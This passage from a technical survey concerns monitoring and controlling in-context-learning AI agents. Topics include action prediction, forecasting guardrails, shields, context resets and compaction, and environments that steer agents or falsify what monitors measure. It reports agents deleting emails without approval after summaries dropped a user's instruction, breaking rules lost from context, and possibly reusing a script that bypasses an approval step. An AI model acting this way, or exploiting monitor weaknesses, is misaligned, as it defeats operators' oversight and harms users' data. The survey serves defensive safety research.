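An in-context learner draws its next action from π_θ(a | s, H), where s is the current state and H is the saved context. Running the network once gives the probability of every available action, including those the agent has never tried. To compute these probabilities, an operator needs the network's weights and the complete context in the format the agent reads. An operator who also controls the random numbers used for sampling can predict the exact action. A shield that replaces actions after the agent chooses them needs none of this, because it receives each proposed action before it takes effect.

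Predicting even one step is harder for language-model agents, because the model usually writes out some reasoning before it acts. The probability of a tool call is therefore an average over all the reasoning it might write. Estimating that average directly requires running the model many times, but a separately trained predictor can use less compute. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes networks that predict properties of two small reasoning models, such as how consistent their answers are across reruns. These networks were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which based their predictions on the models' written output. However, the small models answered reasoning questions and did not learn from a growing record.

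An observer without access to an agent's weights has only its past behavior, which may not be enough to predict its next action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example in which two different models of the world fit everything the observer has seen an agent do, but would lead the agent to opposite choices after a change in the environment.

Now suppose the operator wants to look two steps ahead. If the agent takes action a now, the probability that its following action is a′ is

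Σ p(s′, r, c | s, a) · π_θ(a′ | s′, H′),

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, reward r and cost c, and H′ is the context with this step added. The first factor describes the world and the second describes the agent. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that access to the policy is therefore not enough to predict later actions. For the agents they studied, the unknown part is the next state. For an in-context learner it also includes the reward and the cost, which enter H′ and can change the agent's choice even when the next state is certain.

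### Two exploration rules on one record

The predictability of an agent's exploration depends on the rule its network has learned. For example, an agent might face a two-armed bandit in which arm A has given a reward on six of ten pulls and arm B on one of two.

One well-known rule, UCB1, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. In the form given in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), the agent picks the arm with the highest score

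average payout + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls, here 12, and n is the number of pulls of that arm. Thompson sampling, the rule from the illustration of shield logs, instead picks the arm with the higher random draw.

| | Record | Average | UCB1 bonus | UCB1 score | Chance under UCB1 | Chance under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0% | 62% |
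| Arm B | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 2.08 | 100% | 38% |

UCB1 picks B. Thompson sampling draws a value from Beta(7, 5) for A and from Beta(2, 2) for B, then picks the action with the higher draw, which is B with probability 5/13, or about 0.38. An operator who knows the rule and the record can therefore predict the UCB1 agent's next action, but can only give odds for the Thompson sampling agent's.

The gap widens over several steps. UCB1 picks B three times in a row whatever the payouts are, while Thompson sampling has only about a 7% chance of doing so, assuming B pays out as often as the agent's estimates imply. If all three of UCB1's pulls fail, B's score drops to 1.24, below A's 1.34, and the agent returns to A. If any of them pays out, it picks B a fourth time. UCB1's fourth choice therefore can't be predicted without knowing the payouts, even though the algorithm is deterministic.

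UCB1's exploration bonus is largest for the arm with the fewest pulls, so the exploratory action that is easiest to predict is also the one with the least data in the agent's record. A learned monitor trained on similar records is likely to be least reliable for that action.

Designers can also choose the exploration rule instead of leaving it to pretraining. *OLIVIA* (2026) uses LinUCB, a version of UCB whose bonus depends on the current situation, to score a language-model agent's possible actions. It avoids Thompson sampling partly because the added randomness "can be harder to diagnose in deployment".

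### Which rule has the network learned?

In principle, a transformer can follow many rules for choosing actions. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) shows that transformers can approximate LinUCB and Thompson sampling in bandits, and UCB-VI, which extends the idea of an uncertainty bonus to problems with many states. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove more generally that, for a fixed number of steps, a frozen transformer can match the action probabilities of a large family of learning algorithms as closely as desired at every possible history. The family includes Thompson sampling, UCB, Q-learning and actor-critic methods. Rules that always take the top-scoring action, such as UCB1, first have to be softened slightly into probabilities.

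These theorems show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, so Wu and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate three algorithms: UCB, Q-learning and an optimal planner for a task with noisy clues. The networks closely matched the choices of all three. On runs longer than those in training, the Q-learning imitator deteriorated more than the other two.

When a network has no algorithm to imitate, the training reward influences which rule it learns. In the clue task, the agent has to identify a hidden target and can first pay for tools that return noisy evidence. Networks that Wu and colleagues rewarded only for the final answer came closest to the optimal planner, which considers how a clue will affect later choices. Networks rewarded for the immediate progress each clue brought came closest to the knowledge-gradient rule, which values a clue only for its effect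 on an immediate answer. When the researchers gave each action more credit for later progress, the networks shifted from the knowledge-gradient rule towards the optimal planner. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed the same contrast when given the task in ordinary language. The pretraining reward can thus change which unfamiliar action the agent will try next in a given context.

Wu and colleagues find out which rule a network resembles by comparing it with candidate rules on histories where the candidates disagree. In the two-arm record above, UCB1 and Thompson sampling give B probabilities of 1 and 0.38, so the total-variation distance between them is 0.62. A network that picks B half the time is 0.12 from Thompson sampling and 0.50 from UCB1, so Thompson sampling is the better description. In general, if the network's distance from a rule is less than half that rule's distance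 from every other candidate, that rule must be the closest. In practice, one history is not enough, and the test can only find the best match among the candidates, not identify the network's internal algorithm.

Two agents can perform similarly but behave differently. The decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, learns to predict the best action for a task from a record of earlier actions and rewards. In theory, it would do Thompson sampling if it had unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested this with networks trained in practice.

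A Thompson sampler for payouts of 0 or 1 uses only the number of pulls and the total payout of each arm. If A has paid out on six of ten pulls and B on one of two, it chooses B with probability 0.38, regardless of the order of the payouts. The researchers sorted each record by reward, which leaves those totals unchanged, and found that the networks' action probabilities shifted systematically in all three types of bandit problem. A network built to ignore order passed this test but failed a second one, in which the researchers changed individual rewards and kept the relevant totals the same.

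Another test checks whether the agent's current probability of choosing an action equals the average probability it expects after its next step. If the Thompson sampler in the example pulls B, a payout raises the probability of choosing B next from 5/13 to 7/13, and a failure lowers it to 3/13. The agent considers both outcomes equally likely, so the average is 5/13, the same as the current probability. This equality must hold for any Thompson sampler over any number of its own imagined steps. Chen and colleagues trained two variants of DPT to predict rewards as well, so that the variants could imagine such steps. One variant failed every test of this kind. The other failed all but two, although its rewards in one set of problems were close to those of real Thompson sampling.

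The tests show that an operator should run the actual network on the record in its original order, instead of applying a textbook rule to a summary. A Thompson sampler may still be a good approximation, because with 5,000 simulated tasks or continuations per test, even small deviations become statistically significant.

### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues measured how well a trained predictor can anticipate an agent's actions several steps ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them back. A prediction counted as correct only if it named all five of the agent's next actions.

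The researchers tested four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by simulating moves in a learned world model. DRC has no explicit planner but behaves somewhat as if it plans, and IMPALA does not plan. For each agent, they trained predictors on up to 50,000 recorded steps. Some predictors received only the current state and action, while others also received the agent's internal computations.

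For MuZero, access to the plan raised accuracy in predicting all five actions from 40% to 87%. If errors at each step were independent, per-action accuracy would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA brought only moderate gains. These activations didn't help at all in predicting whether the agent would step on a marked square, probably because the square didn't affect reward and so the networks didn't learn to represent it. A monitor that reads an agent's activations could likewise miss a hazard that didn't affect reward during training.

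Simulation worked even better than plans when the world model was accurate. The researchers ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned copy of the game, and a predictor given the results outperformed the predictors given MuZero's and Thinker's plans. They then made the world harder to model in three ways: shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, and displaying the player at a slightly wrong position. Action predictions based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans, because a simulated agent may react to situations that would never occur, while a plan is still evidence of the agent's intentions even if its picture of the future is wrong.

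All these policies were fixed, and the agents always took their most probable action. An in-context learner's policy may change, and it may sometimes take less probable actions. A predictor trained on its early episodes would have to anticipate choices that depend on what the agent has learned since. No later study seems to have repeated the measurement on agents that adapt. A useful version would report accuracy by episode, and separately for exploratory steps, because a predictor could score well overall on routine steps alone while missing every exploratory one.

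### Guardrails that forecast consequences

Several guardrails for language-model agents predict the consequences of an action instead of evaluating only the action itself. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's Python version to make a program run. The program then runs, but package managers and other services that depend on the old version stop working.

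SafePred uses a second language model to predict the consequences of a proposed action. The model receives the current screen, the action, the task, a set of safety rules, recent steps and the agent's plan. It describes the next screen, judges how the action would affect the rest of the task, and lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives this assessment and revises both its action and its plan. SafePred does not simulate a chain of future steps, because its developers consider such chains unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere.

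With an agent based on GPT-4o, the share of runs that complied with the rules rose from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks. On WASP, which tests attacks hidden in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. Most of this improvement came from immediate risks. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, the unprotected agent already complied 93% of the time, which fits 41 of 44 tasks. SafePred achieved 44 of 44, and a version without the long-term predictions achieved 41. The long-term forecasts therefore made a difference in about three tasks. (The paper reports a 35% success rate for SafePred on the delayed-risk tasks, but its totals for all tasks imply 25%.)

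*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is much faster, at about 25 milliseconds per call, because it does not generate text. It compresses the run so far into a vector, predicts how the proposed action will change that vector, and computes two scores from the result. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action is itself harmful. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. In training, the target for the prefix-risk score is 1 at a harmful action and decays exponentially with the number of steps remaining before one. The guardrail then allows, holds or blocks the action.

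On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. The percentage fits 26 of 27 runs, so the sample was small. DreamGuard had also been trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark it was not trained on, it intervened before the harmful action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Its false alarm rate was 3.7% on SafetyDrift, but between 10% and 29% on the three other benchmarks.

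DreamGuard, which proposes a competing method, also retested SafePred. In the retest, SafePred flagged 37% of the unsafe runs in SafetyDrift and 15% in ASSE-Security, and needed 7 to 19 seconds per call. These results look far worse than SafePred's own, but the original tests measured how a live agent behaved after receiving SafePred's advice, while the retest measured whether SafePred could recognise danger in recorded runs.

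Of DreamGuard's two scores, only the prefix-risk score meets the test for a policy-dependent monitor. It estimates whether a run that has reached a given point will end in harm. That depends on what the agent does next, and the score learned it from the agents that produced the training data. The immediate-hazard score judges the action itself. For example, whether sharing a confidential file is harmful depends on the file and on who can open the link. Both scores can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, but an in-context learner that changes its habits could make the early warnings misleading while the immediate check remains useful. In ASSE-Security, the immediate check also contributed more. Removing it lowered the F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms, from 82.9 to 52.1. Removing the prefix-risk score lowered F1 only to 80.9, though false alarms rose from 9.8% to 24.9%.

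### More forecasting, without a steady gain in safety

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what forecasts contribute by comparing three arrangements: an agent with no forecasts, one that could request a forecast and ignore it, and one whose actions had to pass a gate based on the forecast. They tested four language models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In most tests, the same model served as both agent and forecaster.

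| Model | Rule adherence, no forecast | Optional forecast | Gate | Safe household success, no forecast | Optional forecast | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

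Rule adherence is a score out of 100 on the digital workflows. "Safe household success" is the share of runs that completed the task and passed every safety check.

Optional forecasts had no consistent effect. In the digital workflows, the agents requested one in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. The gate did better in these workflows, raising rule adherence for all four models by 3 to 10 points. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens as no forecast in the digital workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the completion score on the digital tasks fell from 86 to 77.

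To test the forecasts separately, the researchers used recorded runs and asked seven models whether the current action, or an action up to five steps later, would break a rule. Several models missed many more risky actions when predicting later steps, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never predicts risk is right 95% of the time.

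For the current action, the forecaster only has to judge what the action would do, but for an action three steps later, it must first predict what the agent in the recording went on to do. The decline at longer horizons could therefore come from a poor understanding of the world, wrong guesses about the agent, or both, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the forecasts. When they replaced the explanation given to Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its rule adherence was 3.5 points higher than with the normal gate, but its task completion score was 10.5 points lower. The experiment suggests that the agent didn't need the explanation to benefit from the gate. It doesn't show that the verdict on whether the action was risky was useless, because four of the five kinds of corruption left that verdict intact and changed only the accompanying information.

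The fifth kind reversed the verdict, so the gate tended to block safe actions and admit risky ones. Rule adherence rose to 90.1, the highest value, but the task completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that accomplishes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule, so a useless guardrail can look excellent when only adherence is measured.

### Judging an action and judging a run

These results disagree partly because a guardrail judges one action at a time, but people care about whether the whole run is safe.

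A guardrail that wrongly stops 1% of safe actions, independently at each step, interrupts 39% of safe runs with 50 steps. DreamGuard therefore applies conformal prediction to the highest score in each safe run, not to the scores of individual steps.

Scoring only whole runs can hide whether an alarm came in time to prevent harm. DreamGuard flagged 77% of the unsafe runs in ASSE-Security, but that figure includes any alarms raised after the harm was done. It intervened before the first harmful step in 35% of them, but that figure excludes alarms raised at that step, which would also have been in time because DreamGuard checks each action before it happens. The share of unsafe runs in which it would have prevented the harm is therefore between 35% and 77%.

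Judging each action correctly also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rules throughout a run. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the guardrail tried each action in a separate copy of the environment before allowing it, so it could observe the result instead of predicting it. With Qwen3.5-27B, rule adherence was 84.7, about the same as when the guardrail predicted results, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

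Even a perfect test can pass an action that makes a crash unavoidable. When the cart is at speed 3 with five free cells ahead, a trial of holding its speed detects no problem because the crash comes later. A shield based on the safety value V would reject this action because no safe continuation exists after it.

A guardrail also doesn't need to predict the agent's next action to stop a series of steps that look harmless individually. The DreamGuard paper describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. A guardrail that checks only the last command may allow it as routine. If it also tracks which folders contain confidential files, it can reject the link when the agent tries to create it.

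### Why a shield need not predict the agent

The questions in this section need different information:

| Question | Needs the agent's policy | Needs a model of the world |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next in its current context? | Yes | No |
| Would this action make harm unavoidable? | No | Yes |
| What will the agent do five steps from now? | Yes | Yes |
| Will this run end in harm if nobody intervenes? | Yes | Yes |

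A model-based shield only has to check, as each proposed action arrives, whether it is safe. By the safety filter theorem, it doesn't need to predict later actions. If arm B in the two-arm example is unsafe, the shield blocks it whether the agent proposes it at the next pull, as under UCB1, or at an unpredictable one, as under Thompson sampling.

In practice, the two kinds of prediction are not fully independent, because an exploring agent tends to go outside the data used to train a learned world model. Knowing the agent's exploration rule can help designers decide where to improve the world model before deployment. They can run the frozen policy on many plausible contexts, collect the unfamiliar actions it tends to choose, and test the shield on those first.

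Predictions about the agent can also save time. If a safety check takes several seconds, the shield can compute the next action's probabilities and check the most likely actions first. A wrong prediction then only causes a delay, as long as the system can safely wait. A human supervisor can use longer-range forecasts to see when interventions are likely to become frequent. Predictions about the agent become essential to safety only when nobody can build a world model and a fallback that are good enough for the second question. The guardrail is then policy-dependent, because it has to estimate how the run will end with this particular agent in control.

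## Truncating or resetting the context as a fallback

Everything an in-context learner has learned since deployment is in its context H, unless it also keeps notes elsewhere. An operator can undo this learning at once by deleting H, without changing the weights, so deletion is an obvious response when a monitor finds that an agent has learned dangerous behavior. None of the experiments described here tests deletion as a deliberate safety measure. The nearest evidence comes from agents with different context lengths and from language-model agents whose software shortens the context to save space.

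### What each kind of deletion leaves behind

A context reset deletes everything in the context, so the agent picks its next action from π_θ(a | s, ∅), where ∅ is an empty context. If the reset comes between two episodes and the task has not changed, the weights, context and environment are all as they were at the start. The next K episodes therefore have the same probability distribution as the first K, and the agent has to learn the task again.

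A reset in the middle of an episode is less predictable. In pretraining, an empty context typically comes with a starting state. If the context is cleared when the agent is halfway across a room, the agent gets a combination of inputs it has rarely or never seen, and it may not act as it did at the start.

Truncation deletes part of the record, usually the oldest part. A rolling window truncates at every step, so the agent sees only its most recent steps. The remaining entries show how the agent has acted lately, but not always why. Suppose an agent hit an obstacle in its first episode and has walked around it ever since. Once that episode drops out of the window, the agent can still see a safe route, but it has no record of the collision to warn it against leaving that route.

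Compaction, which is common in language-model agents, replaces the record with a summary. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, distinguish methods that select some of the old entries from methods that write new text. They prove that new text can sometimes hold the answers to the same questions in less space. Both kinds of method discard information before anyone knows what the agent will need next. Most deployed agents build each summary on the previous one, so an omitted fact stays lost unless it comes up again.

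### Back to the starting behaviour

A reset returns the agent to the behaviour it had after pretraining, which may not be safe. In the SCARED experiments, the safety cost per episode was highest when the agents had the least context and fell as the context grew.

The effect of a reset depends on the training objective. An agent that met SCARED's limit in every episode would still meet it after a reset. The Q-Barrier objective limits only the average over a deployment, so frequent resets could repeat the early episodes that exceed the limit and cut off the later ones that bring the average down.

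*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) has the closest measurement for language models. It tested seven models on nine tasks in which a request conflicts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. With the rule in the full context, the models broke it in none of 189 runs. When the rule had never been in the context, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. Most of these actions are normal and helpful unless a company forbids them, so the models were not misbehaving. But a full reset would likewise leave an agent without its rules if they were only in the context.

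A reset also doesn't change the state of the environment. Deleted emails stay deleted, and if the cart is at speed 3 with five free cells ahead, it has to brake at the next step whether or not its agent has a context. A fallback policy must therefore take over first, bring the system to a state in which it can safely wait, and stay in control until the operator has dealt with the context.

Agents that can write files need a further check. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that coding agents can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading their own work on disk. This helps them finish the task, but an agent that has saved a script for bypassing an approval step may also find and reuse it after the reset.

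### The price of learning again

An invented example shows the downside of a reset. Suppose an agent's expected cost is 10 in its first episode, then 7, 5 and 4 in the next three, and 3 in every episode after that. It has ten episodes, and the operator considers intervening after the fifth.

| Action after episode 5 | Costs in episodes 6 to 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the context | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 |
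| Reset | 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 | 29 |
| Restore the context saved after episode 2 | 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 18 |

If nothing was wrong with the context, the reset adds 14 to the total cost because the agent has to find the same hazards again. With a budget of 8 per episode, it also causes a second overrun, in episode 6.

Now suppose the agent has settled on a harmful habit and would incur a cost of 9 in every remaining episode. Keeping the context would then give a total cost of 45, and a reset would reduce that by 16. The reduction depends on how many episodes remain. With one episode left, a reset would raise the total cost slightly, from 9 to 10, and with two it would lower it slightly, from 18 to 17.

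Frequent resets are worse still. An agent that loses its context after every episode never gets below a cost of 10. In a deterministic environment, an agent that always takes its most probable action would repeat the same moves from the same start until it set off the alarm again, and another reset would lead to the same result.

### How much context do these agents need?

Moeini and colleagues found that in SafeDarkRoom, SCARED did better with long contexts and safe algorithm distillation did better with short ones. They tested SCARED with contexts of 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps, and it struggled at 150, which is five full episodes. The 3,000-step context couldn't include more history than the 1,500-step one, because 50 episodes of at most 30 steps total at most 1,500 steps. They tested safe algorithm distillation at 100, 500 and 1,000 steps.

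Their explanation is that a network learns to connect distant events more easily when it can try things out during training than when it has only a fixed set of records. If so, truncation would probably harm SCARED but might not harm the distilled agent. But these experiments compare agents built for different context lengths, and don't show what happens when an operator shortens the context of a finished agent.

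*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to that case because it tests trained agents well past the length used in training. Their performance got much worse, and in SafetyPoint and SafetyCar a rolling window of the training length did not prevent this.

SafetyPoint's return fell from 0.64 at episode 20 to 0.34 at episode 100, while its cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. SafetyCar shows why such an agent shouldn't be judged by its cost alone. Its cost had fallen from 1.4 to 0.2 at episode 50, but the robot now rarely reached its goal. By episode 100 the cost was 2.3, and the robot still rarely reached the goal.

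A regular full reset might work better here than the rolling window. If the operator reset the SafetyPoint agent after every 20 episodes, each round would, on average, match the agent's first 20 episodes for as long as the task stayed the same. The expected cost would fall to 1.7 again in the last episode of each round. However, costs would be higher at the start of each round, when the agent has to find the goal and the hazards again.

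### What summaries leave out

Unlike resets, summaries can keep the important parts of the record, but measurements of how well they preserve safety rules are discouraging. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b that could list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When its context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software replaced the context with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletion.

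The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. The comparison between behaviour before and after compaction is less reliable, because the message to continue came only after compaction.

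Wang and colleagues then tested many summaries of long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. On average, only 17% of the user's constraints survived. Truncation was among the worst methods. Keeping just the five most recent turns lost essentially every constraint that the user had stated at the beginning. Truncation did better on real programming tasks, where it kept 17.5% of 126 constraints because some agents had repeated them while working.

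In the tool-use sessions, the length of the original record also mattered. About 90% of constraints survived when the software compacted 10,000 tokens, but far fewer survived when it compacted 100,000. Compacting earlier and more often may therefore preserve a larger share of the constraints in each summary, but it also creates more chances to lose them.

In Chen's experiment, compaction raised the share of runs with a violation from 0% to 30%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. Violations rose most for rules that exist only in the context, since deletion removes them. Violations of company rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. Models often follow those norms without being told because they learned them in training, and deleting context does not change the weights.

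Chen also tested whether the length of the context caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rules with a long, uncompacted context. It broke a rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted that rule, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke a rule in one of 15 runs with its own summaries and in eight of 15 with summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

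For two models, compaction produced more violations than never stating the rule. Chen suggests a summary can present the forbidden request as a normal pending task. DeepSeek-V4 had 16 violations in 27 runs with compaction and 10 in 27 when the rule was never stated, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, a full reset would sometimes be safer than a bad summary.

These tests used artificial requests or filler conversations. Salle and colleagues studied recent models on long, realistic tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rewriting a program from scratch. The two models with the largest context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored about the same whether the software compacted their context early or late. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 at reproducing research papers with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction.

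Summarization hurt rule retention more than task scores. The programming tasks came with three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no submission derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, and after ten summaries about two were missing. If every summary independently kept each rule with probability 2/3, almost none would survive ten rounds, because (2/3)^10 is less than 2%. Some rules must therefore be much easier to retain than others, or some models much better at retaining them. These figures measure how many rules were missing, not how many were broken, but they show that an operator can't conclude from a good task score that a deletion was harmless.

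### Keeping rules and records outside the context

The best-supported design rule is to store constraints outside the text that may be deleted. Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, puts the exact text of each rule back into the context after every compaction. It used about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to 0% in 189 runs. With so few runs, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. In a smaller test, rules in the system message, which the software never compacted, also stayed as effective as before.

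Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's constraints and append them to each summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints, and the models complied in 93% to 96% of test questions. Asking the summarizer to pay attention to constraints helped much less, keeping under 40% in the long chats.

Restoring a rule may not be enough if the summary has also changed the task. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete spam. An operator should therefore store the original request along with the rules.

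The monitor also needs its own memory. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 8, and the Q-Barrier shield's software reads those costs from the context. After a reset, the full budget of 10 would appear to remain, and the episode could end with a total cost of 18. A shield that starts from pessimistic assumptions is less vulnerable to this error. If the car's adaptive shield lost its friction measurements, it would again assume an icy road, which is slow but safe.

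Keeping a copy of the old context for the monitor doesn't work for every monitor. The Q-Barrier critics estimate the agent's future cost based on how it would act with a given context. If they use the old context after a reset, their estimates apply to the agent as it was before the reset. Using the new, empty context instead deprives them of the same information about hazards that the agent has lost. A list of known hazards, or a shield built from a model of the world, doesn't have this problem.

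A list of hazards should be stored in a data structure rather than as a paragraph in a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the result only needed to show whether a given item was in the set. A model that used the result did little better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard compact table for testing set membership, made far fewer errors at the same size. Bloom filters suit hazards because they can wrongly report a safe place as a hazard but never miss a hazard on the list. At about ten bits per item, a filter for 15,000 hazards takes 18 kilobytes and raises a false alarm for about 1% of safe places. The shield can check it before every action, whatever has happened to the agent's context.

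### Restoring an earlier context

An operator can save the context at intervals and restore a version that has passed a test, rather than clearing it completely. Because the weights are frozen, the same state and context always give the same action probabilities, so the restored agent is the one the operator tested. In the invented example, restoring the context from episode 2 adds 3 to the cost of a healthy run, compared with 14 for a full reset. For the SafetyPoint agent, restoring the context from just before episode 20 would bring the next episode's expected cost back to 1.7 if the task has not changed.

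Language-model agents often already have the material needed for this fallback, because their software stores the full transcript. Writing a new summary from the transcript is slow, whereas a saved context is available immediately. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5 would take about 26 minutes and $13 to summarize an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens.

Giving the agent access to the old record does not have the same effect as restoring it. Salle and colleagues tried a version of compaction that saved the full context to a file and told the agent where to find it. No model scored higher than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the research papers.

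The main difficulty is choosing which snapshot of the context to restore. If the agent picked up its bad habit before the snapshot, restoring it also restores the habit. The restored context may also be out of date, listing files the agent has since deleted or describing a door as open after someone has closed it. And an agent that resumes the same task from the same context may well learn the same habit again, unless the operator removes the cause.

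### When to reset

Resetting the context on a fixed schedule requires no detector. The Q-Barrier results support resetting before the context grows longer than the length used in training, and the operator can do this between episodes, when the machine is at rest. The interval between resets has to be long enough for the agent to make up for the performance it loses while relearning.

Whether to reset the context after an alarm depends on how often the alarm is right. In the invented example with five episodes left, keeping the context has an expected loss of 15 + 30p, where p is the probability that the agent has picked up the harmful habit. A full reset has a loss of 29, so it is better than keeping the context only if p is above 47%. Restoring the context from episode 2 has a loss of 18, so it is better than keeping the current context if p is above 10%, provided that the saved context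 is sound.

Many alarms would fall between these two figures. Suppose something goes wrong in 1% of episodes, and a detector catches 90% of these cases but also raises an alarm in 5% of normal episodes. Only about 15% of its alarms are then real. Responding to every alarm with a full reset does more harm than good on average, while restoring a saved context does slightly more good than harm. False alarms are especially likely in agents that learn in context because their exploration sets off many anomaly detectors.

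A known task change or corrupted rewards or costs are more reliable triggers than an anomaly score. After a task change, much of the old record is out of date, and the agent will keep learning from corrupted entries until someone removes them. In both cases the operator can often delete just the affected entries, though a network that wasn't trained on records with such gaps may respond unpredictably.

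Any automatic trigger also needs a limit. If the same alarm goes off again soon after a reset, the cause is probably in the weights or the environment, and another reset will only repeat the damage. The fallback policy should then keep control until a person has reviewed the case.

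## Environments that steer what the agent learns

Resetting the context achieves little if the environment causes the bad behaviour. An in-context learner contributes only its own actions to the context H. The states, rewards and costs come from outside, so whatever produces them influences what the agent learns. Designers can't simply block these inputs, because the agent needs them to improve. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), language-model agents with frozen weights and an external memory learned from verdicts and corrections on their past work. With Mistral Large, the success rate on single trials was 2.6 times that of a baseline with a fixed document store.

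### What steering does to a shielded agent

An environment can undermine a shielded agent by changing what the agent tries to do, by falsifying what the monitor measures, or by leading the agent to a harm that the specification does not cover.

Suppose the environment rewards the agent for speed. With many such rewards in its context, the agent proposes accelerating at speed 3 with five free cells ahead, and the filter brakes instead. The safety filter theorem covers every sequence of proposals, including those an opponent induces through false rewards, so the guarantee still holds. But the agent may receive less reward and spend more time at the edge of the safe set.

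Now suppose the distance sensor reports seven free cells when there are five. By that reading, holding speed would leave four cells, and the cart needs three to stop, so the monitor admits the action. Only two cells actually remain, so the cart can no longer avoid the wall. The theorem assumes that the monitor receives the true state, which it doesn't here. If the designers know that the sensor never overstates the distance by more than two cells, they can subtract two from every reading. This restores the guarantee, but the cart then brakes too early whenever the sensor is right.

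The guarantee does not cover harms outside the specification. If the specification doesn't forbid blocking a fire exit and the environment rewards the cart for parking in front of one, every action on the way there passes the check. Bajcsy and Fisac list several ways to tell an AI system what counts as failure, including fixed rules, a user's direct feedback and inference from a user's behaviour. The last two depend on the interaction, so an environment that steers the agent might also change the specification.

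Monitors that read the agent's context are more exposed to false entries than the cart's filter is. The Q-Barrier critics take H as input, so a false entry that makes an action attractive to the agent could also lower that action's predicted cost. The remaining budget has the same weakness, because it falls only when the software records a cost.

### The environment as an opponent

Model-based shields can allow for whatever the environment does physically. The safety value of a state is then the value of a game:

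V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_u min_d V(f(s, u, d)) }.

ℓ(s) is again the safety margin, u is the action the system executes, and the disturbance d is the environment's move, from a set D that the designers choose. Because the minimum over d comes after the maximum over u, the environment can respond to the system's action. If V(s) ≥ 0, the system can avoid failure whatever the environment does within D.

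Rewards do not appear in this equation, so false rewards cannot change the safe set. False measurements can still cause errors, because the equation assumes the true state s is known. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define their game over the AI system's internal state, which represents everything the system considers possible given its observations.

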